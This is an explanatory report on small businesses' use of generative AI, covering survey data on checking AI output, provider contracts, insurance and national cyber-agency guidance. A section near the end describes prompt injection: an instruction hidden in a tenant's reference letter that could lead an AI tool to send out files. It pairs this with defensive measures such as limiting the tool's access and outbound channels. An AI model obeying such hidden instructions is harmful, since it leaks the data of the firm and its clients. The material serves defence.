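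Some firms also turn to AI for technical knowledge. When Bianchini and colleagues asked businesses how they met their digital skills needs, 29% said they hired consultants or other experts, 24% asked friends and family, and 21% used generative AI. Respondents could pick up to three answers, so some firms may use a chatbot and also pay a consultant.

This could weaken checking because a contractor who answers a question often also notices problems the owner didn't ask about. When the lettings agency's accountant answers the question about the plumber's VAT, she also notices that the owner hasn't said who hired him. If the owner asks a chatbot instead, the accountant has no chance to notice the gap. Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues report a starker example, in which a health business told the Federal Reserve's researchers that it used AI to interpret scans "instead of a live radiologist", at the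 physician's discretion. The physician can still overrule the AI, but no longer has a specialist's reading to compare it with.

Dropping the contractor may still be right when little is at stake, because the fee can exceed the expected loss from a wrong answer. But an owner who gets used to asking the chatbot about single invoices may also start asking it about the whole year's accounts, where more is at stake.

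The surveys don't identify the contractors whose work AI replaced, so they can't show whether small businesses are losing professional advice. In the Federal Reserve Banks' survey, 83% of AI users applied it to writing or marketing and 38% to administration, so much of the lost work may have belonged to copywriters and designers rather than to professionals such as tax advisers. Other firms had no contractor to replace. Of the SMEs in the OECD survey that used generative AI and had experienced a skill gap, 39% said AI helped to fill it, and some of them would otherwise have relied on the owner's guess.

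Relying less on contractors could improve checking. A firm might draft its own contracts with AI and pay its solicitor only to review them. This would count as lower reliance, although the solicitor still reads every contract. The numbers are also small, since 14% of the 31% using generative AI is about 4% of all SMEs in the survey.

In the OECD survey, 83% of businesses using generative AI said it had not changed how many staff they needed, while 9% said they needed fewer and 6% said they needed more. Twice as many said it increased their need for highly skilled workers as said it reduced that need. A third reported a lighter workload, which could leave more time to check the AI's output if owners chose to use it that way.

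A single survey in which owners describe their own firms can show only that some of them buy less outside help. To find out whether AI is replacing the advisers who would catch its mistakes, researchers would have to follow the same firms over time and record which adviser each one dropped, who took over the work, and how many errors got through before and after.

### What owners worry about

Clark reports that 92% of businesses in the FSB's survey had worries about AI, up from 73% in 2023. The most common worry was inaccurate responses, at 54%, followed by security and the abuse of intellectual property at 39%. Legal liability worried 30%, and 27% were unsure how to use AI legally, ethically and responsibly.

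The FSB questioned 904 owners in November 2025, according to National Technology News' *FSB says AI fears preventing small businesses from adding £42bn*. It used the results to call for standard "model cards", on which AI providers would have to disclose where they store a firm's data, whether they train on it and who is responsible when something goes wrong. As a lobby group, the FSB has reason to emphasise worries that support its requests. But inaccuracy was also the top worry among AI users in the survey by the Federal Reserve Banks, which were not running such a campaign.

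In that survey, 46% of the firms using AI named accuracy as a challenge, compared with 25% of those planning to start within a year. Those still planning worried more about cost, training time and finding the right tool. Many owners seem to discover how often AI is wrong only once they use it. It is less clear why the other 54% of users did not name accuracy. Some use AI only for jobs where a mistake hardly matters, and others may be getting wrong answers without noticing.

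Satisfaction is an equally poor guide to risk. Goldman Sachs reports that 93% of small businesses using AI say it has had a positive effect, but some of those owners may not yet have discovered a mistake, such as a chatbot's VAT error.

In written answers that Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues collected in late 2024, some business owners described how they were careful with AI. A precision machine shop used it for some simpler work but didn't fully trust it, because the shop's parts have to be perfect. Others had a writer review AI-drafted copy before they used it. An owner who writes grant applications liked AI for changing the tone of a text but found it "fairly useless" for catching errors. These owners were all judging work they knew well, so their answers don't show how they would handle a less familiar subject, such as employment law.

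### What people mean when they say they check

The most detailed evidence on how people check AI output comes from a survey of the general public. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). The researchers work at Google, which sells AI, and at the research arm of the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public service campaigns. Fewer than half of the respondents used generative AI for work.

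The survey asked people in an open question whether they check AI results, and if so why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they check rarely or never. Only 25% described comparing the output with other sources, which is about a third of those who said they check. Because the question was open, others may compare sources but not have mentioned it.

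The reasons people gave fit the simple model fairly well. They checked when the topic was important, the output would go to a client, or a mistake would embarrass them. They skipped it when little was at stake or when checking would use up the time AI had saved. One person wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". Others had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the tool. Stopping is sensible for someone who is good at finding errors, but someone who misses most errors will also see a long run of apparently correct answers.

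A further 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, seems absurd or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who rely on these signs will never check output whose only errors are hard to spot. For example, a rent increase letter based on last year's law looks normal to someone who hasn't heard that the law changed.

For these reasons, the 75% is not an estimate of d, the share of errors a firm catches. d depends on both the share of wrong answers a person checks and how often a check reveals the error. Suppose one owner rereads every answer, which reveals 20% of the errors, while another checks only half of the answers, but against the official guidance, which reveals 80% of the errors in them. In a survey, the first would say they "always" check and the second "sometimes", even though the first catches 20% of all errors and the second catches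 40%, if the second chooses at random which answers to check.

The word "check" describes what both of these owners and many others do. In the public survey, it included reading the text through, searching Google, opening the AI's links, asking a second AI tool and asking an expert. Someone who opens a link and sees a government logo may feel they have checked the answer without finding the sentence that contradicts it. People may also overstate how often they check because it sounds responsible. At least one respondent's employer required checking.

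Many people apparently want to check AI output but don't know how. When Kelley and colleagues showed participants sample messages, the participants preferred prompts to verify the results over reminders that AI makes mistakes. Some asked what they were supposed to do, and one wanted suggestions for doing it "quickly and easily". A large firm can write a checking procedure for each kind of document, but at the lettings agency somebody has to work out how to check between viewings.

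Professional training is no guarantee either, as the clinician in Huang and colleagues' X-ray example showed. Huang and colleagues could estimate that clinician's d because they had the correct reading for each X-ray. A survey has no correct answers to compare against, so measuring d requires giving people AI output with errors the researcher already knows about.

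## What AI sellers say about risk, and who bears the loss

There is little independent survey data on shadow AI or how long owners spend checking AI output. Companies that sell software, IT services or insurance do ask about both, but each has reason to prefer certain answers.

### Four company surveys from 2026

Pax8, a Denver company, runs a marketplace where IT suppliers sell AI and cloud software to small businesses. For a report in October 2026, it surveyed 1,150 owners, executives and managers who help choose technology at firms with 5 to 499 staff in the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden. According to IT Business Net's *Pax8 Research Finds Small Businesses Are Building AI Faster Than They Can* (2026), 35% of the firms using AI had discovered tools, workflows or agents running without official approval in the past six months.

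*Two-thirds of small firms using AI now build their own tools* (Constantin, 2026) lists rates of 55% for Sweden, 42% for the United States, 24% for Britain and 19% for Germany. Weighting these by the number of interviews gives 35%, so Pax8 apparently pooled the answers without adjusting for population. Sweden and Germany each supplied 200 interviews, though Germany has about eight times as many people. Without Sweden, the combined figure would be about 31%. The most relevant figure for a British lettings agency is 24%.

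Pax8 asked firms what shadow AI they had discovered, which depends on how hard they look. Swedish firms found the most, but they were also the most likely to put the AI they build through a formal, documented review, at 45%, compared with 23% of British firms, the least likely. Four countries are too few to establish a pattern, but a firm that finds an unapproved tool may be managing the risk better than one that has never looked.

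The review figures also look worse than they are. In *SMBs Are Building AI, But Lacking Governance*, Mousicos (2026) reported that 36% of American firms that build their own AI tools had a formal, documented review, and another 41% reviewed their tools consistently without documenting it. Together, 77% had a regular review, and an undocumented review may be all that a firm of six needs. Mousicos still concluded that small businesses were failing to govern their AI effectively.

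An earlier Pax8 survey shows how a broad category can raise a headline number. Channel Dive reported that nine in ten of the 400 American business leaders surveyed were using or experimenting with AI. *SMBs and AI* (Sivesind, 2026) splits this into 61% using AI in daily operations and 29% experimenting. Even the 61% is about three times the Census Bureau's figure for all American firms, probably in part because Pax8 looks for respondents involved in technology decisions.

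Sage, which sells accounting software, and the website Startups.co.uk surveyed more than 400 founders, owners and senior executives of British startups. Half had shared sensitive company information with public AI tools in the past 30 days, according to O'Sullivan (2026), in *Startups Don’t Trust AI, Yet Half are Leaking Sensitive Data*. A founder could reasonably count both a draft price list and a customer's medical history as sensitive, and "leaking" is a strong word for sharing the price list. The article also warns that nobody can delete or contain information once it has gone into a public model, but does not distinguish between founders who had opted out of training and those who had not.

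In the same survey, 90% of AI users worried that their private information could train someone else's model. O'Sullivan describes these respondents as "SMEs using AI", although startups are a small and unusually technical part of that group. The survey also found that 62% said they were wasting AI budgets on fixing connections between separate tools, a finding that favors a company selling integrated business software.

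Enterprise Nation, a British small-business network, had the best sample of the four. Its report, *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* (2026), covers 1,320 decision-makers at firms with fewer than 250 employees. Strand Partners, a polling company, surveyed them online in May 2026 and made the sample representative by region, size and sector. Google, Sage, Dell and Square are partners in both the research and Tech Hub, the advice programme that the report promotes.

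In this survey, 39% of firms used AI at all and 21% used it regularly. Low figures suit Enterprise Nation, which calls the shortfall "exactly the gap Tech Hub is built to close". One passage in the report mistakenly gives 39% as the share of firms that don't use AI, but its other figures put that share at 61%.

MoneySuperMarket, a comparison site that firms can use to find business insurance, surveyed the smallest sample, 250 sole traders and owners of businesses with up to 49 employees. IT Brief UK's *Small firms lag on AI security training, survey finds* (2026) reports that only 10% provided AI security training. That percentage seems to be based on all respondents, including people who work alone and so have nobody to train. If half the sample worked alone, the share of employers providing training would be 20%.

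MoneySuperMarket also found that 44% of owners worried that using AI without proper safeguards could expose them to cyber threats. Owners who worry about this are more likely to buy insurance. If the site used those words in its survey, the question led owners towards agreeing, because "without proper safeguards" already implies danger. The site then applied the 44% to Britain's 5.64 million small businesses to estimate that 2.48 million owners were worried. With 250 respondents, sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way, or 350,000 owners.

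These surveys are still useful, especially where a result doesn't benefit the sponsor. In Enterprise Nation's survey, 64% of firms would ask an accountant, bookkeeper or business adviser for advice on technology, and 32% would ask a technology provider. Comparisons within one survey also tend to be more reliable than its totals, because all respondents were recruited the same way and asked the same questions. For example, 46% of one-person firms didn't trust AI enough to use it, compared with 27% of firms with 50 to 249 staff.

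Pax8 also asked decision-makers how much time they personally spend reviewing, editing or fact-checking AI work, which independent surveys of small firms have largely neglected to ask. It found that 55% spend three or more hours a week and 7% spend at least ten. At eight minutes a check, the time assumed in the simple model, three hours is enough for about 22 checks, or roughly half of what the example agency produces in a week. But some of that time goes on editing, and the hours don't measure how many errors the owners caught.

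### A better plan or a paid expert

Pax8 tells IT suppliers that AI risk is a reason for small businesses to hire them. In a March 2026 release, its president, Nick Heddy, told them that "Trust is the product". Pax8's *AI Breaking Historic Link Between Revenue Growth and Headcount for SMBs* names three quick ways to earn revenue, including an "AI Governance Audit", in which the supplier looks for shadow AI at its existing clients and then sets up policies. A survey that finds shadow AI at a third of firms would help suppliers sell that audit.

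It can be worth paying an IT supplier to examine a firm's systems. At the lettings agency, the supplier may find accounts that the owner doesn't know about, and can remove the administrator's old access to landlords' bank details before anyone connects an AI agent. A subscription won't do this by itself, and few firms in the OECD's platform survey did it regularly.

But an IT supplier usually can't tell whether a VAT answer is right, so an audit does little about wrong answers. Cost is another obstacle. Enterprise Nation asked firms about a service that would assess their technology, recommend tools and give follow-up support. About a fifth would pay more than £100 a year for it, while 42% would use it only if it were free.

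AI providers tend to say that the right plan takes care of risk, since it keeps business data out of training and requires approval before an agent acts. The best argument for this view is that built-in defaults protect people who will never configure anything. On a business plan, a company's chats stay out of training even if nobody there knows the setting exists, whereas a written policy helps only if people remember it.

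Kirsty Lockwood, an upholsterer in mid-Wales profiled by Enterprise Nation, has used ChatGPT to choose a legal structure for a not-for-profit venture and write its governance documents. She compares AI to driving, where she relies on "car companies to keep me safe". Many owners probably think the same way, and it is unrealistic to expect all of them to study privacy settings.

This is also an argument against individual plans, which have the opposite default. The owners least likely to change any settings are therefore safer on a business plan than on an individual one.

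A business subscription can't stop the property manager from using a chatbot on her own account. It helps if staff sign up with their work email, because OpenAI and Anthropic may attach such an account to the firm's business account after giving notice. The administrator can then see and control it. At a six-person agency, this takes some of the owner's time but no money, though someone who wants to hide their use of AI will use a private address.

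### What the contracts promise

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one contract for individual plans and another for business plans. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* cover ChatGPT for individuals in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Private customers keep their rights under consumer law and can go to their local courts.

An addendum at the end changes this for anyone who uses the service for business. It caps OpenAI's liability, applies California law and sends disputes to courts in San Francisco. The business must also indemnify OpenAI, which means paying OpenAI's costs and losses if someone else brings a claim over the business's use of the service. A lettings agency that uses a personal ChatGPT account therefore lacks a consumer's legal protection, even though the consumer default on training still applies to it.

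Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply to its individual plans, with separate terms for some regions. An archived version of the terms for the European Economic Area and Switzerland defines a consumer as someone acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession. A business owner in those regions who uses Claude Pro mostly for work would not count as a consumer under that definition.

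If a user on an individual Claude plan opts out of training, Anthropic will still train on material that its safety systems flag for review and material the user gives feedback about. If the property manager gives a thumbs-down to a bad letter, Anthropic stores the related conversation, including whatever she typed about the tenant.

Business customers get more protection for their data. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid it to train on their content, and the May 2025 text of OpenAI's services agreement allows training only if the customer explicitly agrees. OpenAI promises to delete the customer's content within 30 days after the contract ends, with some exceptions. Anthropic will destroy confidential information on request, except for backups and anything the law requires it to keep. Anthropic keeps chats on its individual plans for up to five years if the user allows training.

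Both business contracts also include a data processing addendum, which sets out how the provider handles personal data. British data protection law requires a firm to have such a contract with any company that processes personal data on its behalf.

Paying for a business plan gives a company little extra protection against inaccurate output. In its business terms, Anthropic does not warrant that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free", and OpenAI makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating them. Both companies also tell users on individual plans to check outputs. OpenAI adds that output is no substitute for professional advice, although many owners use it as one.

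OpenAI's individual terms for Europe go further when output concerns a person. They forbid using that output for any purpose that could have a legal or material effect on the person, such as making housing decisions. If a negotiator at the lettings agency asks ChatGPT which of two applicants would be the better tenant and follows the answer, the agency has broken the contract. It would then have to indemnify OpenAI if the rejected applicant brought a claim against OpenAI.

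| | ChatGPT individual plan used for work in Europe | ChatGPT business plan | Claude individual plan, general terms | Claude business plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customer's content | Yes, unless the user opts out | Only if the customer agrees | Yes, unless the user opts out, with exceptions | No |
| Who checks the output | User | Customer | User | Customer, who must also warn its own users |
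| Cap on provider's liability | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities |
| Provider indemnifies customer | No | For some intellectual property claims | No | For some intellectual property claims |
| Customer indemnifies provider | For claims over its use of the service | For claims over its content, its applications or a breach | For losses from its use or a breach | For claims over its data or prohibited use |

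OpenAI's current business agreement took effect in January 2026. According to a machine-written summary from ConductAtlas, which tracks such contracts, it has the same 12-month cap and requires disputes to be settled by arbitration. Anthropic also requires arbitration, which for a British business customer takes place in Dublin under Irish law. Few small firms would start such a case over a £400 error.

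The caps are low compared with what an error can cost. A firm that pays £20 a month could recover at most £240 under a 12-month cap. The intellectual property indemnities are worth more, because both companies' business contracts exempt them from the cap. They could help if a publisher sued over AI-written marketing copy, but they don't cover a wrong tax answer. Both indemnities also have several exclusions, including claims that arise from the customer's own data.

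These terms have a reasonable defence. The customer can know whether an answer about VAT will be used for one plumber's bill or a whole year's accounts, but the provider can't. In the simple model, the two lettings agencies lose £480 and £1,680 a month to uncaught errors. A provider that covered those losses would have to charge 24 to 84 times the price of a £20 subscription, and its customers would have less reason to check the answers.

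This defence is weak because it assumes the customer can check, and many owners will not even know they have accepted that duty. Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from the viewpoint of an EU consumer and raised concerns about responsibility and liability. Birhane also notes that earlier research found people don't understand terms of use well.

The contracts also make users bear the risk of agents. Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for every action Claude takes on their behalf. According to another summary from ConductAtlas, OpenAI updated its terms in September 2026 to require users to set limits for its autonomous agents, monitor them and bear liability for their transactions. Under terms like these, the landlord whose AI assistant agreed to a late rent payment would have had little chance of passing the cost to the provider.

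### If the agency's chatbot misquotes a fee

Suppose a landlord asks the chatbot on a lettings agency's website how much the agency charges to manage a flat. The chatbot's answer is 8% of the rent, but the actual fee is 12%. The landlord signs the agreement without noticing the higher figure, and complains when the first statement arrives. On a flat that rents for £1,200 a month, the difference is £48 a month, or £576 in the first year.

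The agency could point to the signed agreement, but the landlord could reply that the agency's website had misled them. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's claim that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told a passenger. With £576 at stake, most agencies would probably honour the quote to keep the client, and so lose the money whether or not the law required it.

The agency may then try to recover the loss from the software company that rents it the chatbot, but the claim would probably fail. The software company never promised accurate answers, so a wrong one doesn't break the contract, and terms like Anthropic's exclude lost revenue. Those terms also cap damages, though if the agency pays £50 a month, the cap would be £600, just enough to cover the loss.

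It is even harder to hold the company that supplies the language model responsible. If the chatbot runs on Claude, the software company is Anthropic's customer, and the agency may have no contract with Anthropic. Anthropic requires the software company to warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. The software company could later use that warning as evidence that the agency knew the risk. If the chatbot runs on an OpenAI model and the landlord managed to bring a claim against OpenAI, the software company would have to indemnify OpenAI, and a clause in its own contract might pass the cost on to the agency.

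The agency therefore pays, unless the software company has made a specific promise about accuracy. If ten landlords saw the same wrong figure, the agency would lose £5,760 in the first year. English letting agents already have to publish their fees on their websites, so a cheap precaution is to have the chatbot link to that page and never quote a fee.

### What insurance covers

A small British firm may hold several kinds of business insurance. Public liability insurance pays when the firm injures someone or damages their property. Cyber insurance typically covers the cost of dealing with a data breach. Professional indemnity insurance covers claims from clients who lose money because of the firm's negligent work, so it is the policy most likely to apply when AI writes a bad letter.

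If an AI-drafted notice is invalid and a landlord loses six months of a rent increase, the landlord could claim against the agency for negligence. An ordinary professional indemnity policy may well pay, whether a person or a program drafted the notice, as long as the policy doesn't exclude AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover because the policy doesn't mention AI.

A professional indemnity policy would probably not cover the misquoted management fee, because the agency lost its own income and no client lost money. Policies also usually have an excess, the first part of each claim, which the firm pays itself. With an excess of £500, the insurer would pay nothing for the £400 errors in the simple model. This insurance protects a firm from the rare £200,000 error but does little about the steady cost of small ones.

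Since January 2026, insurers in the United States can add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. The exclusions come from Verisk, which drafts policy wording that many American insurers use. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes libel and some copyright claims over advertisements.

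The narrower exclusion could affect many small firms, because many use AI for writing and marketing. It would matter less to a firm that gives a client wrong advice about tax or tenancy law, since general liability policies usually don't cover purely financial losses already. A similar exclusion in a professional indemnity policy would hurt the lettings agency more.

Each insurer decides whether to use the exclusions and in which policies, so the exclusions alone don't show how many firms have lost cover. Reliable figures seem to be lacking. An owner can check their own policy by asking the broker, in writing, whether it would cover a client's claim over a letter that AI drafted.

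## What national cyber agencies tell small businesses to do

National cyber agencies don't sell AI, insurance or IT support, so they have less to gain than most advisers from alarming small businesses. But because their job is security, they offer much more advice about leaks and attacks than about wrong answers from AI.

### The Australian and New Zealand guide

In January 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published *Artificial intelligence for small business* with New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and the Council of Small Business Organisations Australia. The eleven-page guide covers AI services hosted on a provider's computers, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The three risks it describes are data leaks, unreliable or manipulated output, and weaknesses in the supply chain.

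To prevent leaks, the agencies tell firms to find and secure their sensitive information, compare the AI provider's privacy policy with the law, and decide what staff may not upload. Firms should also train and remind staff, who should remove or change personal details before using an AI tool. The agencies also recommend two older security measures, encryption and limiting each person's access to what their role requires.

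To reduce the risk from unreliable output, the agencies recommend training staff to verify it, keeping a person involved in important decisions, and choosing models from security-minded vendors that update them regularly. They also advise monitoring the AI for unusual behaviour and regularly reviewing any process that uses it. To manage supply-chain risk, they advise the owner to look into the vendor's reputation and suppliers, read its terms on data, and find out how it would report a breach.

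The one worked example is a chatbot for customers. The firm should collect only the data the chatbot needs, choose a reputable supplier, and have contract clauses on data protection, breach notices and uptime. If the subject is legal, medical or financial, a qualified person should review the chatbot's responses "before taking any action". That could work for a chatbot that helps staff, but a customer on the lettings agency's website reads the answer immediately and may act on it. The agency could follow the advice only by having the chatbot pass such questions to a person, and many tenants' questions are legal, such as those about deposits or notice periods.

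The guide ends with nine statements for the owner to tick. Four cover what data the firm can safely share, what data the tool collects and where it goes, who owns the data, and whether the provider trains on it. The others cover the benefits and risks of AI, fact-checking, staff training, the vendor's security and what to do after an incident. Five of the nine begin with "I know" or "I understand", so an owner could tick them without changing anything the firm does. None of the nine covers what the AI tool is allowed to open or do.

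### What an owner can do alone

The agencies don't rank these measures by difficulty. For a firm like the six-person lettings agency, they fall roughly into three groups.

| What it takes | Measures from the guide |
|---|---|
| About an hour of the owner's time | Decide what staff may not upload and tell them; check the training setting; replace personal details; limit what a chatbot collects; find out whom to contact after an incident |
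| Outside help | Compare a provider's terms with privacy law; assess its certification and its suppliers; restrict access to files; have a qualified person review legal or financial answers |
| More than most small firms can manage | Monitor the AI for anomalies; review critical processes in real time; negotiate contract clauses on breaches and uptime |

The upload rule can fit on one side of paper. At the lettings agency, it might forbid health details, bank details, identity documents and tenants' names. The *AI Resource Guide* from the University of Houston SBDC, an American advice centre for small businesses, suggests the even simpler rule of assuming that the public may see anything typed into a public AI tool. That exaggerates the danger, but staff can follow the rule without reading a privacy policy.

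Checking the training setting takes a few minutes per account. On individual plans, each account has its own setting, so three employees with personal accounts have three settings to check. Replacing personal details is also quick. A property manager, for example, can ask for a letter to "the tenant" and add the name afterwards. But in a small town, a street name and a hospital stay may identify the tenant even without a name.

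The glossary's example of encryption is encrypting customer data before uploading it to an AI tool. This doesn't work as written, because a chatbot can't draft a letter from a file it can't read. The property manager would have to leave the details out or trust the provider with them.

Small businesses usually need outside help to assess a supplier's certification. An owner can probably find out in minutes whether an AI provider is certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It is harder to tell whether the certificate covers the product the firm is buying, or the other companies that product depends on, though an IT supplier could check. The certificate also concerns only security, not whether the chatbot's answers are right. The Australian Signals Directorate has since removed the ISO 27001 example from the web version of the checklist, so owners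 have to work out what counts as a "recognised" framework.

A small firm can't monitor for anomalies if it has no record of what the system normally does and nobody with time to compare. The owner could instead read, for example, twenty of the website chatbot's conversations a month. This would have a fair chance of revealing a wrong management fee that came up often, but would probably miss an attack that lasted one night. Negotiating contract clauses is also impractical, because a firm paying £50 a month normally has to accept the supplier's standard terms or go elsewhere.

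### Knowing where and how to fact-check

The checklist's only item on accuracy is "I know where and how to fact-check the AI system's outputs." This assumes the firm can check them, which many small firms lack the capacity to do. The guide contains no method for checking an answer and no list of reliable sources.

The lettings agency's owner could truthfully tick the box for rent increases, because the official rules are easy to find. Checking the chatbot's answer about the plumber's VAT is harder, because an owner who doesn't know which details matter may look up the wrong rule and conclude that the chatbot was right.

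A single tick also hides differences between tasks. The owner could instead list the five or six jobs the firm gives AI and write beside each one the document or person to consult if an answer is in doubt. A blank beside "payroll tax" would be more informative than a tick because it would show that the owner has not identified a way to check that work.

The cyber agencies that tell staff to verify outputs also don't say which ones are worth the time. At eight minutes each, checking all 200 of the example agency's monthly outputs would take nearly 27 hours. The cyber agencies sensibly recommend human involvement "especially in high-stakes or sensitive operations", but they don't explain how an owner can recognise such operations.

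### The evidence behind the advice

The guide gives three short examples but no data on outcomes. In one, the contractor uploaded health records to an AI system. In another, a lawyer filed citations to court cases that AI had invented and was then barred from running a law practice.

The third case, on supply chains, is about an education business that suffered a data breach in April 2024. A hacker got in through a weakness because nobody had installed the available security patch. The guide doesn't mention AI in the case or say whether a supplier was responsible for the missing patch. The case gives businesses a good reason to install updates, but the guide doesn't include this among its three measures for supply chains.

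Cases like these show that a kind of harm can happen, but not how common it is or whether firms that follow the guide suffer less of it. A reader can't learn anything about AI policies from the contractor's case without knowing whether the organisation already had one forbidding the upload. The organisations may also not have been small, since the education breach affected tens of thousands of people and the contractor's case involved a government programme.

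The agencies can reasonably defend giving this advice without trial evidence. A trial of AI policies would need many firms and perhaps a year, and the tools would have changed before it ended. Owners were already using chatbots, so waiting would also have carried risks. A rule about what can be uploaded to them takes so little time that it would be worth having even if it prevented only an occasional leak.

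Much of the advice also comes from older security practice, some of which researchers have tested on real attacks. For example, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cyber Essentials mark* (2025), a certification standard for organisations with little IT expertise, lists ordinary security requirements, with a column for anything that AI changes. In the parts on staff, equipment and data, 14 of the 22 clauses apply to AI unchanged.

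This defence is strongest for data and access, where the old problem and the new one are nearly the same. An employee who can't open the landlords' bank details can't paste them into a chatbot. The defence is much weaker for wrong answers. The nearest older practice is teaching staff to spot fraudulent emails, which often have signs that anyone can learn, such as an odd address or an urgent demand for money. A wrong answer about VAT may have no such sign. The agencies could have told owners which measures are based on experience and which are only their best judgment.

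### Whether to forbid unapproved tools

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a briefing on shadow AI on 7 September 2026. Its central argument, quoted in ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know*, is that where security policies "cannot meet business needs", employees will probably keep adopting AI services before anyone has assessed them. If an owner bans chatbots without offering an alternative, employees may use them just as much and the owner may know less about it.

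According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the NCSC wants organisations to reduce shadow AI without expecting to eliminate it, because they can't block every tool. The agency recommends clear limits and open discussion of the tools staff would like to use. This advice is milder than ITPro's description of the briefing as a "crackdown" suggests.

To show that the problem is widespread, the NCSC cites Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, in which 71% of British employees said they had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. Microsoft sells Copilot, which an employer might approve instead. In Pax8's survey, only 24% of British small firms using AI had recently discovered any unapproved use. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Microsoft's survey covers whether employees at organisations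 in general had ever used such tools, while Pax8's covers what managers at smaller firms had recently noticed. Still, the gap is consistent with many owners not knowing what their staff use.

The 71% doesn't show that strict policies cause shadow AI. Only 2% of the businesses in the 2024 OECD survey prohibited generative AI, so bans can't explain much of the shadow AI at small firms. A likelier reason is that the owner has never chosen a tool or set a rule. The NCSC's reasoning predates AI. Its earlier guidance, *Shadow IT*, explained that people who use unapproved software rarely mean any harm and are usually struggling to do a task with the tools they have.

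The Australian government's *Manage unapproved AI use* adds that some people hide their use of AI because they think of it as cheating or don't want to look lazy. Giving them a better tool won't remove these reasons. The document recommends making it safe for staff to be open about using AI and telling them which tools are acceptable.

Singapore's written rules are stricter. A firm that wants the Cyber Essentials mark must list all the AI tools it uses, including free ones, and use no software without approval. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions*, for organisations of all sizes, includes lists of allowed and forbidden AI tools. In Germany, the Mittelstand-Digital Zentrum Chemnitz's *Unternehmensleitlinien zum Einsatz von KI* (2026), a guide to writing company AI rules, covers limiting shadow AI, labelling AI content and the EU's AI Act.

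The British and Singaporean approaches conflict less than they seem to, because the owner can't complete Singapore's list unless staff admit what they use. At the lettings agency, the owner could ask the other five people over coffee what they use, promise that nobody will get into trouble, and then pay for one tool that does most of what they want. This is much easier than it would be in a company of thousands, though the property manager may still hesitate to tell her employer that a chatbot writes her letters.

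A ban on uploading particular data, such as medical notes, can still make sense. Even if staff sometimes break it, careful employees will know what not to upload.

### Hidden instructions and AI agents

Small firms get much weaker advice on prompt injection than on data leaks. The Australian and New Zealand guide defines prompt injection as malicious instructions "embedded in user inputs" and gives the example of a hacker who tricks a chatbot into revealing confidential data. That covers a stranger typing into the lettings agency's website chatbot, but not a would-be tenant who hides an instruction in a reference letter. In that case, the user is a negotiator who doesn't know the instruction is there.

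The guide's measures have the same gap. Checking the output doesn't help if the hidden line makes the tool send a file to someone, because the file has already been sent by the time anyone reads the output.

The Canadian agency puts defending against prompt injection first among its ten actions. Most of the nine measures it lists for this are for people who build or run AI systems, such as isolating the system's own instructions and filtering its output. The last three are more useful to a small firm. They reduce the AI's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted content, and its ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker generally needs all three to steal data through a hidden instruction, so removing one can block the theft. For example, the lettings agency could let an AI tool read applicants' letters but give it no access to the accounts and no way to send email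 or open web links. An owner could set this up with an IT supplier's help, and it wouldn't depend on anyone spotting the hidden line.

The main document on AI agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), produced by six agencies from Australia, New Zealand, Britain, Canada and the United States. CISA (2026), the American cyber agency, announced it on 1 May. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access, and it warns that agents may work faster than people can monitor them.

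AI companies are encouraging small firms to use AI for sensitive work too. Anthropic's package for small businesses, for example, includes payroll planning. An owner who strictly followed the agencies' advice to use AI only for non-sensitive tasks would have to give up some of the package's most useful features.

The agencies' advice may be too strict for an agent that only drafts payment reminders and waits for approval. They wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, where one failure can affect many people, and they don't explain how a six-person firm should apply it. Many of the recommendations, such as giving each agent a cryptographic identity or running simulated attacks, are tasks for developers and security teams.

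A few of the agencies' recommendations do suit a small firm. The owner can start with a task that needs little access and give the agent more access only after it has worked well. The owner can also write down what the agent must never do and require approval before it takes an important step. The cyber agencies also suggest considering whether the task is needed at all. If the lettings agency sends landlords a weekly report that nobody reads, dropping the report is safer and cheaper than having an agent write it.

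American owners can also turn to the Small Business Administration (SBA), though its undated advice on AI doesn't mention prompt injection or agents. The SBA tells owners to start small, keep sensitive data out of AI tools, and consult their lawyer if they have one. It also tells them to have another person review anything they make with free AI tools, but an owner who works alone has no colleague to do this.

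The SBA's page tells owners that if AI is part of software they have bought, "those creators are responsible for their product's use of AI." This could mislead an owner into skipping the check that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business contracts leave to the customer.

| Guidance | Confidential data | Unapproved tools | Prompt injection | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate, for small firms | Decide what staff may not upload | Have a policy; nothing on hidden use | Covers instructions in user inputs only | Not covered |
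| NCSC briefing, in Infosecurity Magazine and ITPro | Consider which service to use before sharing data | Reduce, but don't expect to eliminate | Separate NCSC advice | Refers to the joint guidance |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, for all sizes | Keep it out of training; put less personal data in prompts | Lists of allowed and forbidden tools | First of ten actions | Human checkpoints and emergency shutdown |
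| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, for firms with little IT expertise | Assess the harm a leak could do | List every AI tool; use none without approval | Check input data for manipulation | Separate advice |
| SBA, for small firms | Keep sensitive data out | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
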